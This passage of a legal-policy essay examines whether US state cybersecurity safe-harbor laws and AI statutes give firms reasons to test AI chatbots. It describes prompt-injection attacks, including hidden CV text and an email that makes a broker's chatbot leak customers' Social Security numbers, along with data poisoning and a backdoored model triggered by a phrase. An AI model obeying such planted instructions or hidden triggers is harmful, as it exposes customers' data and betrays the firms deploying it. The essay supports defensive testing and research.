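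A "data breach" under the act requires someone to access and acquire personal data without authorisation, creating a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. Many attacks on AI models therefore fall outside the act. If hidden text in a CV moves an applicant to the top of a ranking, or poisoned records train a model to favour an odd phrase, nobody has acquired any data. A rejected applicant might struggle to win a negligence claim over this, but the act would not help the firm defend against one, so it gives the firm no new reason to stop testing.

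### A data breach through a chatbot

The act matters more when an attacker uses the model to steal data, which Aim Security's researchers showed was possible with Microsoft's Copilot. Suppose an Ohio insurance broker with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate adds a chatbot that reads incoming emails and looks up customer records. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the chatbot sends him the names and Social Security numbers of 40,000 customers. The customers sue the broker for negligence.

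The broker has to show that this was a data breach as the act defines it. It was, because the attacker now has records that he had no permission to read, even though the chatbot did. The customers could try to avoid the defence by arguing that the broker was careless to connect a language model to the records at all, whatever its security controls. A court would probably treat this as the same complaint reworded.

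Whether the programme conformed depends largely on how the broker assessed the chatbot. If it added the chatbot after its last risk assessment and nobody examined the change, it probably failed to follow its own programme, and the certificate won't make up for that failure. If it assessed the chatbot but considered only stolen passwords and unencrypted storage, an auditor could easily have approved the assessment.

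The word "anticipated" is harder to apply. If it means threats that this broker anticipated, a broker that didn't know about the attack keeps the defence, much as an executive's lack of actual knowledge can protect a company's forecast. If it means threats that a competent firm would anticipate, the broker would struggle to use the defence, because NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both publicly described this kind of attack. The second meaning is more sensible, since the first rewards firms for not looking for threats. But the legislature didn't write "reasonably foreseeable", so the broker's lawyer could argue for the first.

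A broker would probably keep its defence after a successful attack if it had considered hidden instructions, restricted which records the chatbot could open while reading a stranger's email, and tested the result. The defence depends on how the firm designed and ran its programme, not on whether the programme stopped every attack. A broker that had never considered prompt injection would have a weaker case and would have to persuade the court.

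The same analysis applies if a supplier sold the broker a poisoned model that reveals records when given a trigger phrase. The broker has a better excuse in this case, because tools for finding such a backdoor are scarce. But the act gives the broker no defence if the attacker only alters records and the chatbot then gives a customer false information about her insurance. The act requires the programme to protect data integrity, but the defence covers only theft.

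Chat transcripts could also leave a firm without a defence. Under the act, a firm whose programme protects only "personal information", as defined in Ohio's breach notification law, gets no defence for a breach of "restricted information", a wider category of details that could identify someone and expose them to fraud. Customers share many kinds of information with chatbots, and a firm that wrote its programme before it had a chatbot may not have planned for storing it.

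The one-year deadline for adopting revisions probably won't bring AI-specific controls into these programmes, because NIST is publishing its control overlays and Cyber AI Profile as separate documents, not as revisions of the frameworks in Ohio's list. Once NIST has finished these documents, the legislature could add them to the list for any programme that covers an AI model.

Uncertainty about whether the defence will succeed may encourage firms to test. In the earlier example, a test costing €120,000 reduced a firm's expected liability by €300,000. Suppose tort claims make up 80% of that liability, and the firm thinks it has a 50% chance of proving the defence. Testing still reduces its expected liability by €180,000. If a good test report would raise its chance of proving the defence to 90%, the reduction is €244,000. If the defence were certain to remove the 80%, the firm wouldn't test.

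### What other states remove

| State and year | What the firm can avoid | Main condition | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Tort claims over a data breach | A programme that conforms to a listed framework | Contract and statutory claims |
| Utah, 2021 | Claims over poor security, and over a poor response or notification | A similar programme, and no ignored warning | Claims over a threat the firm knew of and neglected |
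| Connecticut, 2021 | Punitive damages in tort claims | A similar programme, and no gross negligence | Ordinary compensation |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Liability in class actions | No gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Individual lawsuits |
| Texas, 2025 | Exemplary damages, another name for punitive damages | Fewer than 250 employees and a programme suited to the firm's size | Ordinary compensation |

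Utah's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) provides a defence that extends beyond tort claims, and it lets a firm design its own "reasonable security program" instead of following an outside framework. A firm loses the defence if it had "actual notice" of a threat, didn't take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. A report from an outside researcher, like the one Aim sent to Microsoft, would presumably count as notice.

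A rule like this could discourage firms from looking for weaknesses, so Utah's act adds that a risk assessment done to improve security does not count as actual notice. This protects a firm that tests its chatbot, but it could also protect a firm that records in its risk assessment that the chatbot follows instructions in strangers' emails and then does not fix the problem. However, Utah, like Ohio, requires the programme to protect against anticipated threats, and a firm would struggle to argue that it had not anticipated a threat recorded in its own assessment.

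Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021) requires the programme to protect against "any threats or hazards" to the information, omitting the word "anticipated". This leaves firms less room to argue that they did not foresee a threat. The Act also gives firms six months rather than a year to adopt a revised framework.

Texas has similar wording, but much lighter conditions for the smallest firms. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), enacted as SB 2610, a business with fewer than 20 employees needs only "simplified requirements", including password policies and staff training. A business with 20 to 99 employees needs moderate measures, including a basic set of the Center for Internet Security's controls, and one with 100 to 249 needs a full framework. Another clause seems to require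 every programme to conform to a full framework, so it is unclear whether the lighter conditions are enough for the smallest firms. If they are, a ten-person company could qualify without anyone having examined its chatbot.

According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, the law is so narrow and ambiguous that it does little to change the risks Texas businesses face. That small effect is an advantage because it leaves firms with a reason to be diligent. If punitive damages made up a tenth of the liability in the earlier example, a firm shielded from them would still save €270,000 by testing. Connecticut's law is also unlikely to make a firm abandon a worthwhile test.

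Tennessee's law gives firms the least reason to do security work. Tennessee General Assembly's *An Act to amend Tennessee Code Annotated, Title 29 and Title 47* (2024) protects private entities from class actions without requiring them to follow any security framework. Holland & Knight (2024) note that it does not change the existing duty of reasonable care. That duty may have little effect if nobody finds it worthwhile to sue. If a breach costs 100,000 people $50 each, a class action is worth $5 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $50.

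The Tennessee act also covers more attacks than Ohio's. CLM's *Tennessee Raises the Bar on Data Breach Class Actions* quotes the act's definition of a cybersecurity event, which includes "disruption or misuse" as well as unauthorised access. A hijacked chatbot could fit that definition even if it leaked no data. A firm that carelessly skipped an ordinary test for prompt injection would then be safe from a class action unless it was grossly negligent.

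### State laws on AI itself

Texas has a separate AI statute, HB 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026. A defendant isn't liable under the act if it discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing", through feedback from others, or by following state agencies' guidelines. An internal review also counts if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for AI risks.

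Following the framework therefore protects a firm only if it also finds the violation. A firm that finds it by red-teaming doesn't need a framework. This is a much better incentive than Ohio's, but the clause doesn't expressly require the firm to fix what it found. The attorney general can send a notice giving the firm 60 days to fix the violation, but the firm could argue that finding the violation already protects it.

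Attacks on models rarely create the kind of liability that the Texas defence covers. HB 149 mostly prohibits deliberate misconduct, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully, and it imposes no general duty to secure a model. If an attacker hijacks a chatbot and makes it encourage self-harm, the firm has a separate defence because someone else used the system in a prohibited way. Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, although licensed professions face some further sanctions.

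Suppose a Texas company with 200 employees loses customer data through a prompt injection attack on its chatbot. If customers sue for negligence and seek exemplary damages, a general security programme can shield the company from those damages under SB 2610, but a red-team report gives it no protection under HB 149. Texas could combine the two approaches by making red-team testing a condition of SB 2610's protection for any business whose AI model has access to personal data.

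Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further than HB 149. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of high-risk AI, and offered a defence to firms that found and cured a violation and followed NIST's AI risk framework or an equivalent. It never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as focused on transparency and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that it drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, and that only the attorney general can enforce it. Without the duty of care, firms have much less need to use a framework to prove that they were careful.

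The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. *A view from DC* still gave that date on 20 November (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise is not binding, and asks for a written policy that gives firms a chance to cure violations. A written policy would give firms more certainty, and the attorney general could make it depend on evidence of testing.

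Congress could override these state laws. When Governor Greg Abbott signed Texas's HB 149 in June 2025, he attached a statement acknowledging that federal law might eventually prohibit states from enforcing AI rules. If Congress protected companies from state enforcement only when they met a general security standard, it would extend Ohio's uncertainty about chatbots nationwide. Protection without any standard would resemble Tennessee's law.

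### What court cases and breach counts can show

A legal database's copy of Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2026) links two Ohio data-breach cases from 2025 to the defence, but they reveal little about what a qualifying programme looks like. In Court of Claims of Ohio's *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), lottery players argued that the act implies a duty to secure their data. The court rejected this because, by its own terms, the act creates no private right to sue. A firm that follows none of the listed frameworks therefore gives up the defence but doesn't break the act.

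The other case concerned CBIZ, which handles employee benefits. A federal court let the negligence claim against the company continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). Ohio's act didn't end the case at that stage, whether or not CBIZ had invoked it.

Court procedure helps to explain why rulings on the defence take so long. An Ohio court considering an early motion to dismiss looks only at the complaint, so a firm usually can't yet present evidence of its security programme. In 2025, seven years after the legislature created the defence, Ohio courts were also still deciding who may sue. In *Jessica v. Ohio Dept. of Job & Family Servs* (2025), criminals had exploited a flaw in the state's unemployment system to take over claimants' accounts. The Ohio Court of Appeals revived the lawsuit and remarked that no Ohio appeal court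 seemed to have decided before whether a risk of identity theft after a breach is enough to sue.

Court cases couldn't show how many firms improved their security in response to Ohio's 2018 act. Ohio doesn't make firms register their security programmes, so the act produces no count of how many have adopted one. Comparing reported breaches before and after the act would be misleading, because a firm that installs better monitoring discovers breaches it would previously have missed. Many firms operate nationally, and a legal defence in one state may be worth too little to change how they protect systems they use across states.

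Texas offers a better test because its law protects only businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Researchers could count how many businesses just below and just above that size had a full security programme before and after the law took effect on 1 September 2025, then compare the changes in the two groups. The effect would probably be small, because the law removes so little liability.

Studies of whether ISO/IEC 27001 certification prevents breaches face the same difficulty as studies of ISO 14001 and pollution, because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose 2% of careful firms and 6% of careless ones suffer a breach each year, whether or not they are certified. If 80% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, 2.8% of certified firms and 5.2% of uncertified ones will suffer a breach. Certification would appear to cut the risk almost in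 half, when the difference arises only because more of the certified firms are careful.

Following the same firms before and after certification would remove some of this bias, though firms often hire security staff when they seek a certificate. A better study would compare firms that certified because a large customer suddenly demanded it with similar firms whose customers didn't.

Even a convincing fall in breaches might be due entirely to fewer stolen passwords and unpatched servers. To test whether certification helps against attacks on models, researchers could get permission from certified and uncertified firms to send their chatbots the same adaptive prompt injections, then measure how often each chatbot released planted records. Firms that volunteer may be unusually careful, so an insurer that required the test for coverage would get a more representative sample.
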